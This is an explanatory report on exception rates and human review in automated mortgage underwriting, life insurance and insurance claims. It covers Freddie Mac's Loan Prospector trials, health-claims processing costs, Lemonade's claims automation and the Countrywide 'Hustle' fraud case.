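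The 1995 version accepted about 52 percent of applications from low- and moderate-income households, the 2000 version a little over 70 percent, and the 2002 version 83 percent. For better-off households the rate rose from a little over 70 percent to 90 percent. Freddie Mac had allowed the software to accept a wider range of applications, so the share of poorer applicants who would have needed an underwriter fell from about 48 percent to 17 percent.

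These rates leave out applications that Loan Prospector could not score. Counting those lowers the 2002 accept rate to 80 percent for poorer households and 86 percent for better-off ones, which raises the better-off group's exception rate from about 10 percent to 14 percent. The rates also count as accepted some riskier loans for which Freddie Mac charged the lender an extra fee to cover the added risk, instead of having a person review them. Because lenders paid for each application, some did not submit weak ones, so the accept rates do not include those.

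According to Freddie Mac's timeline, in 2001 the company looked at loans on the border between prime and subprime, found that they had performed well over several years, and adjusted Loan Prospector to accept more of them. It expected about 1.5 million borrowers to benefit over five years. A later version reassessed "close calls" using a larger set of credit variables, much as an underwriter might have done with a borderline file, but in seconds.

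For both of those changes, Freddie Mac had loan records it could use to check the software's accuracy. It had a different motive for a change in 2006. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing Goals Prompt Freddie Underwriting Changes* (2006) reported that Freddie Mac was altering Loan Prospector to give thousands of borderline borrowers an Accept and so help meet its affordable-housing goals. The system would favour loans in certain areas or income bands that might otherwise have drawn a Caution. A rising accept rate therefore did not always mean that the software had become more accurate.

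Lenders also had a reason to want fewer Cautions. Gates and colleagues cite a Bank of America executive who told *American Banker* in 2003 that lenders should put as many borrowers as possible through automated underwriting, including higher-risk ones such as new immigrants, to avoid "many manual processes eating around profitability". This is good evidence that a large lender thought exceptions hurt its profits, but not that Freddie Mac raised its accept rates for that reason. The lender paid the underwriter's wages, while Freddie Mac took on the credit risk of the loans it bought, so a lender that sold its loans would gain from looser standards for an Accept even if some of the extra loans defaulted.

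The applications that still needed a person were the more expensive ones to process. When the systems were new, Passmore and Sparks argued in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization* that automation would make low-risk borrowers cheaper to process but might do little for the cost of higher-risk ones. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) noted that borrowers with thin credit histories were still among the exceptions, and that the systems did not consider rent and utility payments. Rent records were difficult to add because no central agency collected them and Freddie Mac would have needed years of results before it could rely on them in a model. Lenders also typically still underwrote the weaker grades of subprime loan by hand.

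### Underwriters against the machine

Freddie Mac also had direct evidence on whether underwriters were better judges than its software. Through an affordable-housing programme, it had bought about 1,000 loans that a major lender had underwritten by hand and made in 1993 and 1994. Freddie Mac's quality-control staff suspected that many fell outside its guidelines, so it scored 700 of the loans on the one-page worksheet in a few hours. Underwriters then reviewed all 1,000 over six months.

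The worksheet and the underwriters each passed about half the loans, but the two halves differed. Freddie Mac kept all the loans. Over the first three years, those that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that passed. Loans the underwriters failed did about as well as those they passed. An account from 2000, quoted by Foote and colleagues, concluded that the six-month review had done little better than "flipping coins".

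In a 2002 paper, Gates, Perry and Zorn repeated the contest, replacing the worksheet with the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector. Foote and colleagues reproduce the published totals, and Gates and colleagues give the results for each combination of verdicts. In the table, a relative delinquency of 1.00 means that a group fell 90 days behind on payments at the same rate as the whole sample.

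| Loan Prospector | Underwriters | Share of loans (1995 version) | Relative delinquency (1995 version) | Share of loans (2000 version) | Relative delinquency (2000 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

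The two middle rows matter most because they show the loans on which the underwriters and the machine disagreed. Loans that the 1995 version accepted but the underwriters had marked down did exactly as well as those that both had accepted. If the underwriters had been able to overrule the machine, they would have turned away nearly half of its accepted loans, with no gain in quality.

The results also cast doubt on exception handling. Under Freddie Mac's procedure, the loans in the bottom two rows would have gone to an underwriter. Underwriters accepted about half of the loans that the 1995 version rated Caution, and those did slightly worse than the ones they rejected. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the underwriters could pick out the good loans.

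The 2000 version accepted 87 percent of the sample, compared with 52 percent for the underwriters, and its accepted loans still had a lower relative delinquency rate, 0.70 against 1.04. But the rate for loans accepted by the 1995 version was only 0.21. Based on the table, the net addition to the accepted group, about 43 percent of the sample, appears to have become delinquent at roughly 1.2 times the average rate. Freddie Mac had found more safe borrowers, but it had also decided to tolerate more risk in exchange for more loans and fewer Cautions, and the Cautions that remained were very risky.

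These results support only limited conclusions. Freddie Mac's own staff wrote the comparison, and the company charged lenders to use the method that performed better. All the loans came from one lender's affordable-housing programme, and Freddie Mac already had doubts about them. With the 2000 version, each of the two Caution groups contained only 60 or 70 loans.

More seriously, the sample contained only approved loans. The lender's underwriters had already rejected the applicants they thought worst, so nobody can know how those people would have repaid. If that first screening removed the obvious bad risks, the second set of underwriters had only the difficult cases left to sort and would look less skilful than they were. The 2000 version also benefited from hindsight, because Freddie Mac built it after seeing several more years of mortgages succeed and fail.

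The test provides little evidence about applicants unlike those in the programme. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) studied the FHA's decision in August 2016 to rely more on algorithms for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts, and they explain why the effect on such borrowers is hard to predict. Software may misjudge someone with unconventional income or an unclear credit history, because it cannot easily collect information that a person would get by asking. But it may also make fewer mistakes than a person, and it is less subject to conflicts of interest.

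### Bigger loans and dearer houses

The comparison of 1,000 loans tested whether the machine chose well among applicants, but it could not show what would happen when a large part of the market adopted the same rules. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied this by comparing the first lenders to use Loan Prospector with the first to use Desktop Underwriter, before and after 1994. Both groups automated at the same time, but only the Loan Prospector group got new rules. The lenders' choice of system depended mainly on which company they already sold loans to, not on who their borrowers were. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the rules from the effect of automation.

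The new rules allowed borrowers to carry much more debt. Manual guidelines usually limited a borrower's total debt payments to 36 percent of income, with some discretion. A 1996 report described Loan Prospector accepting ratios as high as 72 percent, generally when the borrower had a strong credit score, a large down payment or substantial savings to compensate.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared home-purchase loans to borrowers in the same ZIP code and income group. On average, 22 percent of the loans were worth more than 2.5 times the borrower's income. Among lenders that adopted Loan Prospector, that share rose by about 2 percentage points, or about 10 percent, relative to the Desktop Underwriter group. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2025), put the increase at around 18 percent. The effect was no larger for poor borrowers than for rich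 ones, and it almost disappeared for FHA loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, where other rules still applied. This pattern suggests that the software caused the increase.

House prices also rose. In areas where the early Loan Prospector lenders' market share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher, prices rose an extra 1.8 percent over three years. Prices in areas with more Desktop Underwriter lenders did not rise significantly more than in areas served by similar lenders that had not automated early, so automation alone apparently did not raise prices.

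Early Loan Prospector lenders also saved little time. They closed loans 3.6 days sooner than similar lenders and refused applications 11.3 days sooner. Faster refusals let lenders spend less on applications that earn them nothing, but most of the time needed to close a loan evidently went on other tasks.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extend these results to the whole country and calculate that the two systems could account for a 16 percent rise in house prices between 1993 and 2005. They warn that this depends on strong assumptions, especially that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones. Foote and colleagues had earlier accepted that the new models loosened limits on debt in the 1990s, but they attributed the boom of the 2000s to a widespread belief that prices would keep rising. The disagreement is partly about timing and partly about who benefited. If lenders had adopted the systems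 at once and mainly lent more to poorer people, prices should have jumped early and in poorer areas, which they did not. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that adoption was gradual and that borrowers at every income level got larger loans.

If Johnson and Tzur-Ilan are right, Freddie Mac's evidence was less reassuring than it seemed. A borrower who loses a job can avoid default by selling the house if it has gained value. Looser rules may have raised house prices, which would have helped the loans made under those rules perform well for a time and made further loosening look safe. A mistake in a shared system also affects every lender that uses it, while an underwriter's bad habits affect only the files that person reviews. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices in different counties moved more closely together when their lenders had adopted the same system early.

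In 2023 lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's automated system to underwrite around two-thirds of new American mortgages, including some that a human underwriter then reviewed.

### Life insurance

A traditional application for life insurance involves a medical examination, with blood and urine samples, and an underwriter who reads the results. Munich Re's *A decade into accelerated underwriting* dates the first programmes that let some applicants skip the tests to 2012. Insurers call this accelerated underwriting, and it relies on other evidence, such as prescription records and driving history. An underwriter still makes the decision on most accelerated applications, so they are not necessarily automated.

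Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) asked 30 American insurers about the applications they handled in 2024. On average, about 12 percent qualified for a fully automated decision, 47 percent for an accelerated process that still involved a person, and 41 percent went through traditional underwriting. The share that qualified to skip the tests, whether or not an underwriter was involved, rose from 42 percent in the 2021 survey to 59 percent in the 2025 one. It ranged from 15 percent at one insurer to 100 percent at another.

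Those figures show which route an application could take, based on the applicant's age, the product and the amount of cover. Many applications that start on the quick route do not finish on it. Insurance Business' *AU gains momentum as insurers tackle mortality and efficiency* gives more detail from Gen Re's previous survey, in which 57 percent of applications were eligible. Underwriters reviewed 83 percent of the eligible applications. Of those they reviewed, they approved 43 percent and sent 39 percent back for full underwriting. Insurers approved 14 percent of eligible applications automatically and another 36 percent after an underwriter's review. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 28 percent of all applicants were approved without medical tests, including about 8 percent who were approved without an underwriter's review as well.

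Munich Re, a reinsurer like Gen Re, found similar results in a separate survey of 27 insurers. Its *2024 AUW Survey Results* reports that an average of 11 percent were accelerated with no human review. More applicants had become eligible since 2020, but the share who got through without the tests had barely changed.

Munich Re suggests three explanations. Insurers have opened their programmes to larger policies, with an average maximum of $2.5 million, and they examine applicants for that much cover more closely. They have also bought more data, which can create exceptions as well as remove them. Medical claims and electronic health records reveal conditions that a driving record would not, and any of these can disqualify an application from the faster process. Finally, some insurers may be limiting approvals on purpose, because some applicants misrepresent their health and this is harder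 to detect without a blood test.

Insurers measure the effect of skipping the tests as mortality slippage, which compares the expected death rate of people who skipped them with that of people who went through full underwriting. In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 66 percent of the insurers that gave an estimate put it between 6 and 15 percent. Most said this was in line with their expectations, and many build it into their prices. The slippage comes mainly from having less evidence rather than from less human review, since an underwriter still sees most accelerated applications. To check their estimates, insurers send some eligible applicants for tests anyway or audit policies after issue.

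These insurers named speed and sales more often than savings when Gen Re asked for their top three goals: 52 percent named a faster decision, 41 percent higher sales, 34 percent a lighter workload for underwriters, and 24 percent lower costs. The median accelerated application took 7 days to reach a decision, compared with 22 for a traditional one. Faster decisions may also lead more customers to accept a policy. Customers took up 86 percent of the policies approved through automated underwriting and 63 percent of those approved the traditional way, although the automated group was probably younger and healthier.

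The gap between life insurance and mortgages is slightly smaller than the figures suggest. Loan Prospector accepted 88 percent of applications in 2002, but the lender's staff still had to check the borrower's documents, whereas Gen Re's 12 percent refers to applications that need no human intervention. Even so, life insurers face a harder problem. Mortgage software could use a standard credit score for most borrowers, while much of what a life insurer wants to know is in a doctor's notes. Only a quarter of the programmes in Munich Re's survey routinely used electronic health records, and insurers complained that the records were often unavailable, incomplete or hard to use. Life insurers also wait longer to learn whether their decisions were sound. Freddie Mac could learn a good deal from three years of mortgage payments, but most people who buy life insurance live for decades afterwards.

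The insurers in Munich Re's survey nevertheless predicted, on average, that 49 percent of their business would need no underwriter by 2030, more than four times the current share. The cautious insurers cited the work of obtaining new data and redesigning applications. Some of the more optimistic insurers expected better health records, and some expected a shortage of underwriters. Such a shortage had also pushed mortgage lenders towards software in the early 1990s.

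## Insurance claims: how many still need a person, and what each costs

Health insurers have automated claims much further than life insurers have automated underwriting. American health plans needed a person for about 63 percent of claims in 2002, but only about 21 percent by 2011. Car and home insurers started later. A survey in early 2023 found that only 7 percent of their claims were handled entirely without a person.

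### Health claims

The longest series of figures comes from America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), the insurers' trade association, which surveyed its members about claims processing every few years. Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine, reports that members decided 37 percent of claims automatically in 2002, 75 percent in 2009 and 79 percent in 2011. The 2011 survey covered more than 453 million claims.

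In 2005, health insurers could process 71 percent of electronic claims automatically but only 44 percent of paper ones, according to AHIP figures in ThinkAdvisor's *Studies Rate Health Claim Processing Efficiency* (2006). The sample was nearly 25 million claims that 26 plans processed in one week, and 75 percent of them were electronic (Chin, *More doctors file electronically, industry says*, 2006). Those figures imply that insurers could process about 64 percent of all claims automatically. A consultant Chin interviewed thought the electronic share was closer to 68 percent, which would lower the overall rate only slightly, to 62 percent.

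| Year | Claims decided automatically | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 37% | 63% |
| 2005 | about 64% | about 36% |
| 2009 | 75% | 25% |
| 2011 | 79% | 21% |

Electronic filing explains only part of the early improvement. *Proportion of “Clean” Claims* (2015), a blog post that appears to draw on the 2002 survey, reports that 49 percent of electronic claims and 27 percent of paper claims were decided automatically. If those rates had stayed the same while electronic filing grew from 44 to 75 percent of claims, the share of all claims decided automatically would have risen only from 37 to about 44 percent. The other 20 points of the increase came from systems that could automatically decide more claims of both kinds.

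Software vendors often say that people still handle 15 to 20 percent of health claims. The nearest survey result is AHIP's 21 percent, which is 15 years old, and no trade body appears to have published an industry-wide rate since. AHIP's 2005 survey left out Medicare and Medicaid, and AHIP used it to argue that doctors' billing mistakes were slowing payment while Congress was drafting a bill on health information technology.

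Doctors and hospitals sent 98 percent of medical claims electronically, according to the yearly index of administrative transactions from the industry group CAQH (2025), the main current source on health administration. The index doesn't measure how many of those claims a person then worked on, but it does contain a clue about exceptions. Only 24 percent of attachments, the supporting documents that an insurer may need before it can decide a claim, were sent fully electronically. Software can therefore read ordinary claims as they arrive, but not most of the extra evidence for difficult ones.

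### What one percentage point is worth

In AHIP's 2011 survey, insurers spent $0.99 to process an automatically decided claim, $3.99 to process a pended claim, and an average of $1.36 across all claims, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Electronic claims offer faster receipt, processing*. If the $3.99 includes the automated processing, then in the cost formula a is $0.99 and h, the cost of human work on one exception, is $3.00. Each percentage point of exceptions then adds 3 cents to the average cost of a claim, which is $30,000 per million claims, or about $13.6 million across the 453 million claims in the survey.

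The published figures are not quite consistent. With an exception rate of 21 percent, the formula gives an average cost of $1.62, not $1.36, which would require a rate of about 12 percent. The most likely explanation is that plans pended only some of the claims their systems could not decide, and that staff handled the rest more quickly. If all 21 percent count as exceptions, the human work on each one cost an average of $1.76, and each percentage point of exceptions cost $18,000 per million claims instead of $30,000.

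On either reading, human work accounted for 37 cents of the $1.36, or 27 percent. For the invented insurer with $60 exceptions, the share was 92 percent. At $30 an hour, $3 buys six minutes of work, enough to correct a membership number but not to read a hospital record. Either most pended claims were easy to fix, or AHIP left the cost of clinical review out of its figure.

These small sums help explain why staff still review many rare kinds of exception. Suppose an insurer receives 10 million claims a year and one rare kind of exception makes up 0.1 percent of them. Automating those decisions would remove 10,000 reviews and save about $30,000 a year. If writing, testing and updating the rules costs more than that, the insurer should leave the claims with its staff. The insurer could also save the $30,000 by having the system pay or deny all 10,000 claims without any new rules. AHIP's measure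 would show the same efficiency gain, because it includes the cost of processing but not the cost of mistakes.

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, estimated that private insurers made errors on 19.3 percent of paid claims in 2011 and 9.5 percent in 2012, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *32 Statistics From the 2012 National Health Insurer Report Card* (2012). A $3 review breaks even if it has a 3 percent chance of correcting a $100 error. By that standard, many reviews would have been worth doing, although insurers have little reason to pay for reviews that would correct underpayments.

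AHIP's costs also leave out the clinic's work on an exception. In the last three editions of CAQH's index, medical providers spent on average between $7.19 and $8.03 on an administrative transaction done by hand, and between $2.65 and $3.45 on one done electronically. Those averages cover many tasks besides claims, such as checking a patient's eligibility. Still, a clinic that has to find a record and send it in by hand may well spend more on a pended claim than the insurer does.

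### Motor and property claims

Articles about insurance technology often repeat that only 7 percent of claims are processed without human involvement. The figure probably comes from an April 2023 report by Aite-Novarica, a research firm now called Datos Insights. Contentree's *Straight-Through Processing in Underwriting and Claims* (2023), a short summary of the report, gives the figure as 7 percent of personal lines claims. Personal lines are policies that individuals buy, chiefly for cars and homes, so the figure doesn't cover health claims.

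Its basis is also fairly thin. The publisher's page for Datos Insights' *Straight-Through Processing in Underwriting and Claims* (2023) describes a survey of chief information officers at 57 insurers, covering seven lines of business, so fewer than 57 may have answered for personal lines. According to Contentree's summary, many insurers also do not track their straight-through rates systematically, so some answers may have been guesses.

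Few insurers publish the share of their claims that still needs a person. Lemonade, which does, is an American company that sells renters, home, pet, car and life insurance mostly through chatbots. At the end of 2025, its system handled roughly 55 percent of claims from start to finish, according to its *Form 10-K*, an annual report to regulators. The other 45 percent went to people because the claims bot wasn't authorized to settle them or had flagged a concern. The bot assigns each of these claims to an employee based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule.

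The gap between 7 and 55 percent comes partly from what the companies insure. A pet insurance claim usually starts with a vet's bill, so it is more like a health claim than a claim for a kitchen fire. Lemonade credits part of its recent gains to more instant settlements in pet and renters insurance (*Shareholder Letter Q2 2026*, 2026). It does not break the 55 percent down by product, so its rate for cars or houses could be much lower.

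The best recent evidence on motor claims is about cost. Insurers report a loss adjustment expense ratio, the cost of handling claims divided by premiums earned. In the second quarter of 2026, Lemonade's ratio was 5 percent overall and 7 percent for car insurance, and the company put the industry average at about 9 percent. Most of its car customers start a claim in the app, often after the app detects a crash. The work that follows is harder to automate because a collision may involve an injury, a repair estimate and another driver who gives a different account.

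The ratio can fall even if the same share of claims needs a person. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q3 2025* (2025) shows the overall ratio dropping from 13 to 7 percent in three years. Over the same period, claims volume grew more than 2.5 times while the claims department shrank, so staff per claim fell by over 60 percent. Some of that drop must have come from settling more claims automatically. But the bot also prepares the claims it passes to people, so each exception probably takes less time. Both e and h in the cost formula may therefore have fallen, and the ratio does not show how much each fell.

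Higher premiums also lower the ratio, even when the work stays the same. But Lemonade's spending on claims handling also seems to have fallen in dollars, from about $19 million in the third quarter of 2025 to about $17 million in the second quarter of 2026, while its number of customers rose 15 percent. The size of that drop is uncertain because the published ratios are rounded.

Insurers spend much less on handling claims than on paying them. In the second quarter of 2026, Lemonade spent 60 percent of premiums on claims, about 55 percent on payouts and 5 percent on handling. If weaker review led the company to overpay by a tenth, it would lose about 5.5 percent of premiums, more than it spends on handling. A property or motor insurer therefore has a strong reason to keep people on claims where it might pay too much.

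Published evidence on property claims consists mostly of forecasts and selected successes. Risk & Insurance's *AI Adoption in Property Claims Remains Fragmented Despite Rapid Growth* describes a report in which automated intake cut average processing time from 10 days to 36 hours. It also cites experts who predict that 80 to 85 percent of simple claims could eventually be processed with minimal human involvement. If half of all property claims were simple, that would be 40 to 43 percent of the total.

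### Why published rates cannot be compared

Companies and trade bodies use similar words for very different measures:

| Published figure | What it counts | Human work it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (CAQH) | Medical claims sent electronically | Everything the insurer's staff do |
| 96% (Lemonade) | First reports of a loss taken by a bot | Investigation and settlement |
| 95.5% (Managed Healthcare Executive) | Health claims that major payers resolved on the first pass | Reviews before the insurer's first answer |
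| 79% (Managed Healthcare Executive) | Health claims decided automatically | Later disputes and corrections |
| 55% (Lemonade) | Claims automated from start to finish | Later disputes and corrections |

The second and fifth rows both describe Lemonade on the same date. Reading the 96 percent as a settlement rate would put its exception rate at 4 percent instead of 45. Deloitte also reports a 55 percent figure, but it measures the share of claims that one personal lines insurer handled "virtually" or "digitally" during the pandemic, up from single digits. The virtual claims included those that customers documented with phone photographs, and an adjuster may have examined every photograph.

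The 95.5 percent and 79 percent figures are both for 2011. The first comes from athenahealth, which handles billing for doctors and measures whether a claim needs a second attempt. If an insurer's employee reviews a claim for ten minutes and then pays it, athenahealth counts it as a success and AHIP counts it as an exception.

Rework complicates the count further. Suppose a clinic sends in 100 claims and the insurer's system returns 10 because a detail is missing. The clinic's staff correct them, and all 10 go through without anyone at the insurer handling them. The insurer can truthfully report an automatic rate of 90 percent on the first pass, 91 percent of the 110 submissions, or 100 percent of the claims.

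The automatic rate also depends on whether denials count. IBM compares insurers on the claims they "processed and paid" without human intervention, which excludes automatic denials. AHIP counted a claim as processed whether the plan paid or denied it, and Chin notes that AHIP's 2005 survey did not include the number of claims plans denied. If a system pays 70 claims in 100, denies 10 and sends 20 to a person, its automatic rate is 80 percent counting denials and 70 percent without them. If the insurer then changes the settings to deny those 20 as well, the rate counting denials rises to 100 percent, while the rate without them stays at 70 percent.

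Counting claims instead of claim lines can double the share that needs a person. A claim often has several lines, one for each service, and the AMA's 2012 sample had 1.1 million claims for about 1.9 million services. If 100 claims have two lines each and the system stops 10 lines on 10 different claims, a person has to review 5 percent of lines but 10 percent of claims. The AMA has used both units. One of its accuracy measures, reported in Health Data Management's *AMA Reports on Commercial Payers*, was the share of claim lines on which the insurer's allowed amount matched the contracted fee.

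The share of claims a plan reports as pended can also depend on the time window. The National Association of Dental Plans' *Claims Metrics Survey* (2025) asks members what share they pended within 7 calendar days and what share within 14, with separate answers for paper and electronic claims. A plan could therefore report several different shares without handling any claims differently.

### Which claims stay with people, and why the rate can rise

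Many health claims still need a person because their information is incomplete. In AHIP's 2005 survey, plans held or returned about 14 percent of claims because something was wrong or missing, and these took an average of nine extra days. Since about 36 percent of claims were not automatic that year, more than half of the exceptions probably had some other cause. One such cause is the variety of claims. Doctors in specialties with a wider range of procedures and claim types had less success with systems that decide a claim while the patient is still in the office, according to experts cited by American Medical News (2009).

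An insurer cannot count on keeping the exception rate it has reached, because the benefits and billing codes its rules cover keep changing. If an employer adds a separate deductible for one kind of treatment, for example, staff may have to price those claims by hand until someone programs the change. New billing codes have a similar effect on more claims, since a rule written for an old code will not match its replacement. Before American insurers moved to the ICD-10 diagnosis codes, Managed Healthcare Executive reported speculation that the change would noticeably slow claims processing.

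Clinics can also go back to sending data manually. InsuranceNewsNet's *Increasing Automation of Claims-Related Business Transactions Would Save Healthcare $11.1 Billion Annually* describes an earlier CAQH index in which some transactions became more manual because staff were typing information into insurers' web portals. In February 2024, a ransomware attack disabled Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims between clinics and insurers, and staff submitted claims by hand during the outage. By the next edition of the index, electronic claim submission was back at 98 percent, but the share of attachments sent electronically had fallen from 32 to 24 percent.

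The share of claims that need a person can rise even when the software works as well as before. In late 2025, Lemonade's car business was growing by about 40 percent a year, and the whole company by 30 percent. If car claims need a person more often than pet claims do, that growth will raise the company's overall exception rate.

Storms, floods and fires bring property insurers a rush of claims within days, many of them for serious damage that someone has to inspect. Customers may also stop using automated systems. InsuranceNewsNet's *Study finds drop in digital P&C claims, preference for human touch* describes a J.D. Power survey in which the use of digital tools to report claims fell for the first time, after a period of more severe events, inflation and supply problems. In the survey, many more customers also contacted their insurer for information. The survey measured how people report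 claims, so it is only indirect evidence about exceptions.

When a disaster raises both the number of claims and the share that need a person, the two increases multiply. If an insurer normally receives 1,000 claims a week and 40 percent need a person, its staff handle 400. If a hurricane doubles the claims and raises that share to 60 percent, they face 1,200. An insurer with staff for ordinary weeks must then hire outside adjusters, make customers wait, or let its software settle claims that it would normally send to a person.

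## Removing the underwriter: Countrywide, 2007–08

A firm can also save reviewers' time by no longer having them check cases that its software has accepted. In August 2007, a division of Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, took underwriters off loans that its automated system had approved and let clerks finish them. The division named the process the High Speed Swim Lane, or HSSL, which became known as the Hustle.

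The change is unusually well documented because Edward O'Donnell, an executive in the division, later sued. The federal government joined the case, which made internal emails, quality reports and sworn testimony public. A jury found fraud in 2013, and an appeals court reversed the verdict in 2016 on a point of law. Neither court settled how much worse the loans became as a result of removing the underwriters.

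### The clerk who checked her own work

Countrywide's Full Spectrum Lending division had specialised in subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers. When the subprime market collapsed in 2007, the division turned to prime loans that it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Countrywide's automated underwriting system, CLUES, returned either an Accept or a Refer on each application, much like the systems those two companies ran.

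The fullest account of the workflow is in the *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2015) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which argued one side of the lawsuit. Before the change, a clerk called a loan processor entered the borrower's information into CLUES. If CLUES accepted the loan, it usually attached conditions for the lender to meet before closing. The processor then passed the file to an underwriter, who confirmed that the data were correct, reviewed the conditions and cleared the loan to close.

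One guiding principle of the High Speed Swim Lane was "Loans Move Forward, Never Backward". An accepted loan stayed with the processor, who had typed in the data and now also validated it, cleared the conditions and approved the loan.

An Accept from CLUES was reliable only if the data entered were accurate, so the second person's job was important. If a clerk entered an income that was too high, CLUES would assess the loan as if the borrower earned that much. The problem was worst for stated-income loans, because the borrower did not document any income and someone had to decide whether the figure was believable. Countrywide authorised clerks to make that judgement before they had completed basic underwriter training. It trained them later, but relaxed the requirements when too few could pass.

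Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, ran the project. In December 2007 she told staff by email that "Clues is the underwriter, we should trust it" and that they should rarely add conditions of their own, apart from four routine items such as title and flood certification. She also asked them to protect quality standards and said that the division was copying proven methods from other prime lenders, but she told them to feel "less of a need to double and triple check" their work. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reproduced the email in its *Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2015).

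### Paid for speed

Mairone suspended Countrywide's usual practice of cutting the pay of staff whose loans scored badly in quality reviews. From August 1, 2007, the division also paid bonuses for fast processing and for the number of loans funded, with a target of thirty loans per specialist per month. A clerk who found a mistake in her own data could therefore let it through without a pay cut, but would risk her bonus if she slowed the loan to correct it.

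The division had some warning of the risks. Mairone had led an earlier group that set funding quotas and let processors clear loans. Employees had complained that the pressure drove some processors to clear conditions fraudulently. Mairone answered "sounds like it may work" when O'Donnell forwarded staff concerns that the company no longer cared about quality.

In November 2007 the division was behind its sales forecast. Its chief credit officer wanted the quality reviewers to work with the loan teams on corrections. Greg Lumsden, the division's president, replied that if it missed its budgeted volume, "we will not have to worry about QC and QA", meaning the two quality reviews. On November 29 Mairone made several changes:

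- Quality reports would go only to her.
- Loan specialists would no longer hear about their errors.
- Reviewers would stop visiting the teams to give feedback and coaching.
- Specialists would no longer have to complete checklists that guided them through underwriting tasks.
- The suspension of the quality penalty would continue.

Removing the underwriter had left the specialist as the main check on a loan, and these changes then removed much of what could have helped a specialist improve. The division later lowered base pay, which made earnings depend more on bonuses, and ran funding contests with names such as "On Fire February".

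### What the reviews found

The division's own quality assurance staff looked at loans before funding. A separate corporate department, quality control, audited a selection afterwards and could rate a loan "severely unsatisfactory", which meant that it was not fit to sell to investors such as Fannie Mae. During the lawsuit, experts for the government reviewed another sample. The resulting percentages measure different things:

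| Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|
| 41% | Pilot loans that quality assurance rated high risk before funding |
| Over 80% | Loans that quality assurance rated high risk in autumn 2007, after the full launch |
| 5% | Errors behind high-risk ratings that staff corrected before funding |
| About 30% | Loans that quality control first rated severely unsatisfactory in early 2008 |
| 4.4% to 9.8% | Loans that quality control finally rated severely unsatisfactory over the life of the programme |
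| About 43% | Sampled HSSL loans that the government's expert found materially defective |
| About 41% | The division's other loans that were materially defective, by the bank's expert's estimate |

Jed Rakoff, the trial judge, explained in *Memorandum Order* (2015) that a "high risk" rating meant a serious problem that could make the loan ineligible for sale if left uncorrected. Mairone pushed to expand the programme even though she had seen the pilot result and knew that staff were correcting only about one error in twenty before the loans were funded.

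Bank of America, which had taken over Countrywide, read the figures differently. Its *Reply Brief of Defendants-Appellants* (2015) treats the early reviews as a preview before funding, not as a measure of the loans at the time of sale. At trial, its witnesses had said that these reviews caught procedural faults. A missing form, for example, may break a lender's rules without making the borrower less likely to pay.

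Rakoff rejected this argument. Former employees had testified that the reviews reflected loan quality, and Mairone had accepted that some findings, such as those about appraisals, did. The September 2007 report also listed problems with borrowers' incomes, which directly affect their ability to repay. But the bank had a point about the size of the numbers, because the government's own expert later found that more than half of the sampled loans were sound, so many loans rated high risk were probably sound too.

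The bank also objected to the 30 percent figure, which it called a preliminary finding on a small subset of the division's loans. The final rate for that quarter was 9.8 percent. The government replied that the division had campaigned to get bad ratings overturned. On Lumsden's instructions, O'Donnell and others had set up bonus schemes for employees who succeeded, called the "Sprint Incentive" and the "Poker Run". The bank answered that the auditors worked for a separate department, received no such bonus and made the final decision.

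Neither rate is very reliable. The first came from a subset, and the division had no chance to respond to it. The second came after the division had paid people to dispute the auditors' findings. Both are well below the 43 percent that the government's expert found, which suggests that the reviewers applied different standards or looked at different kinds of loan.

### How the experts reached 43 percent

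The government identified 28,882 HSSL loans that Countrywide had sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its statistician, Charles Cowan, drew a random sample of 600, and an experienced underwriter, Ira Holt, reviewed 526 of them. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points.

A larger uncertainty is whether all the loans belonged in the group. About 11,000 came from field branches, which the bank said had kept the old process, and a company bulletin from the time supports that. The government, however, pointed to Countrywide's loan data, in which loan processors had cleared about 86 percent of those branch loans to close. The trial judge excluded the branch loans when he calculated the penalty but still used the experts' defect rate.

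It is also unclear what the 43 percent should be compared with. The HSSL rate was about ten times Countrywide's internal standard for material defects, which was 4 percent, but only around twice the defect rate of 18 to 25 percent that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac found when they sampled loans they had bought from lenders across the industry. Even the second comparison is rough, because Holt and the buyers' reviewers may have judged loans differently.

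Countrywide's contracts required it to report defective loans to the buyers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, it reported six.

### The evidence about other loans

The jury never heard the bank's strongest evidence, which was its expert's estimate, based on Holt's reviews, that about 41 percent of the loans the division had made outside the High Speed Swim Lane were also materially defective. The rate for Swim Lane loans differed by two percentage points, which is less than the sampling error. Taken at face value, the estimate suggests that removing the underwriter did not make the loans worse.

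The trial judge excluded this evidence as irrelevant. On appeal, the government defended that ruling by arguing that a seller who misrepresents one batch of goods cannot defend itself by showing that it sold another batch that was just as bad. The bank replied that the government's whole case rested on a comparison, since it had told the jury that the new process lowered quality. The bank also wanted to question Cowan about why he had stopped the review early. At a hearing without the jury, Cowan had said that "we hadn't found a difference between Hustle, non-Hustle". At trial he said that finishing the review would not have changed his results much. The government said the two statements were consistent because Cowan's opinion covered only the HSSL loans.

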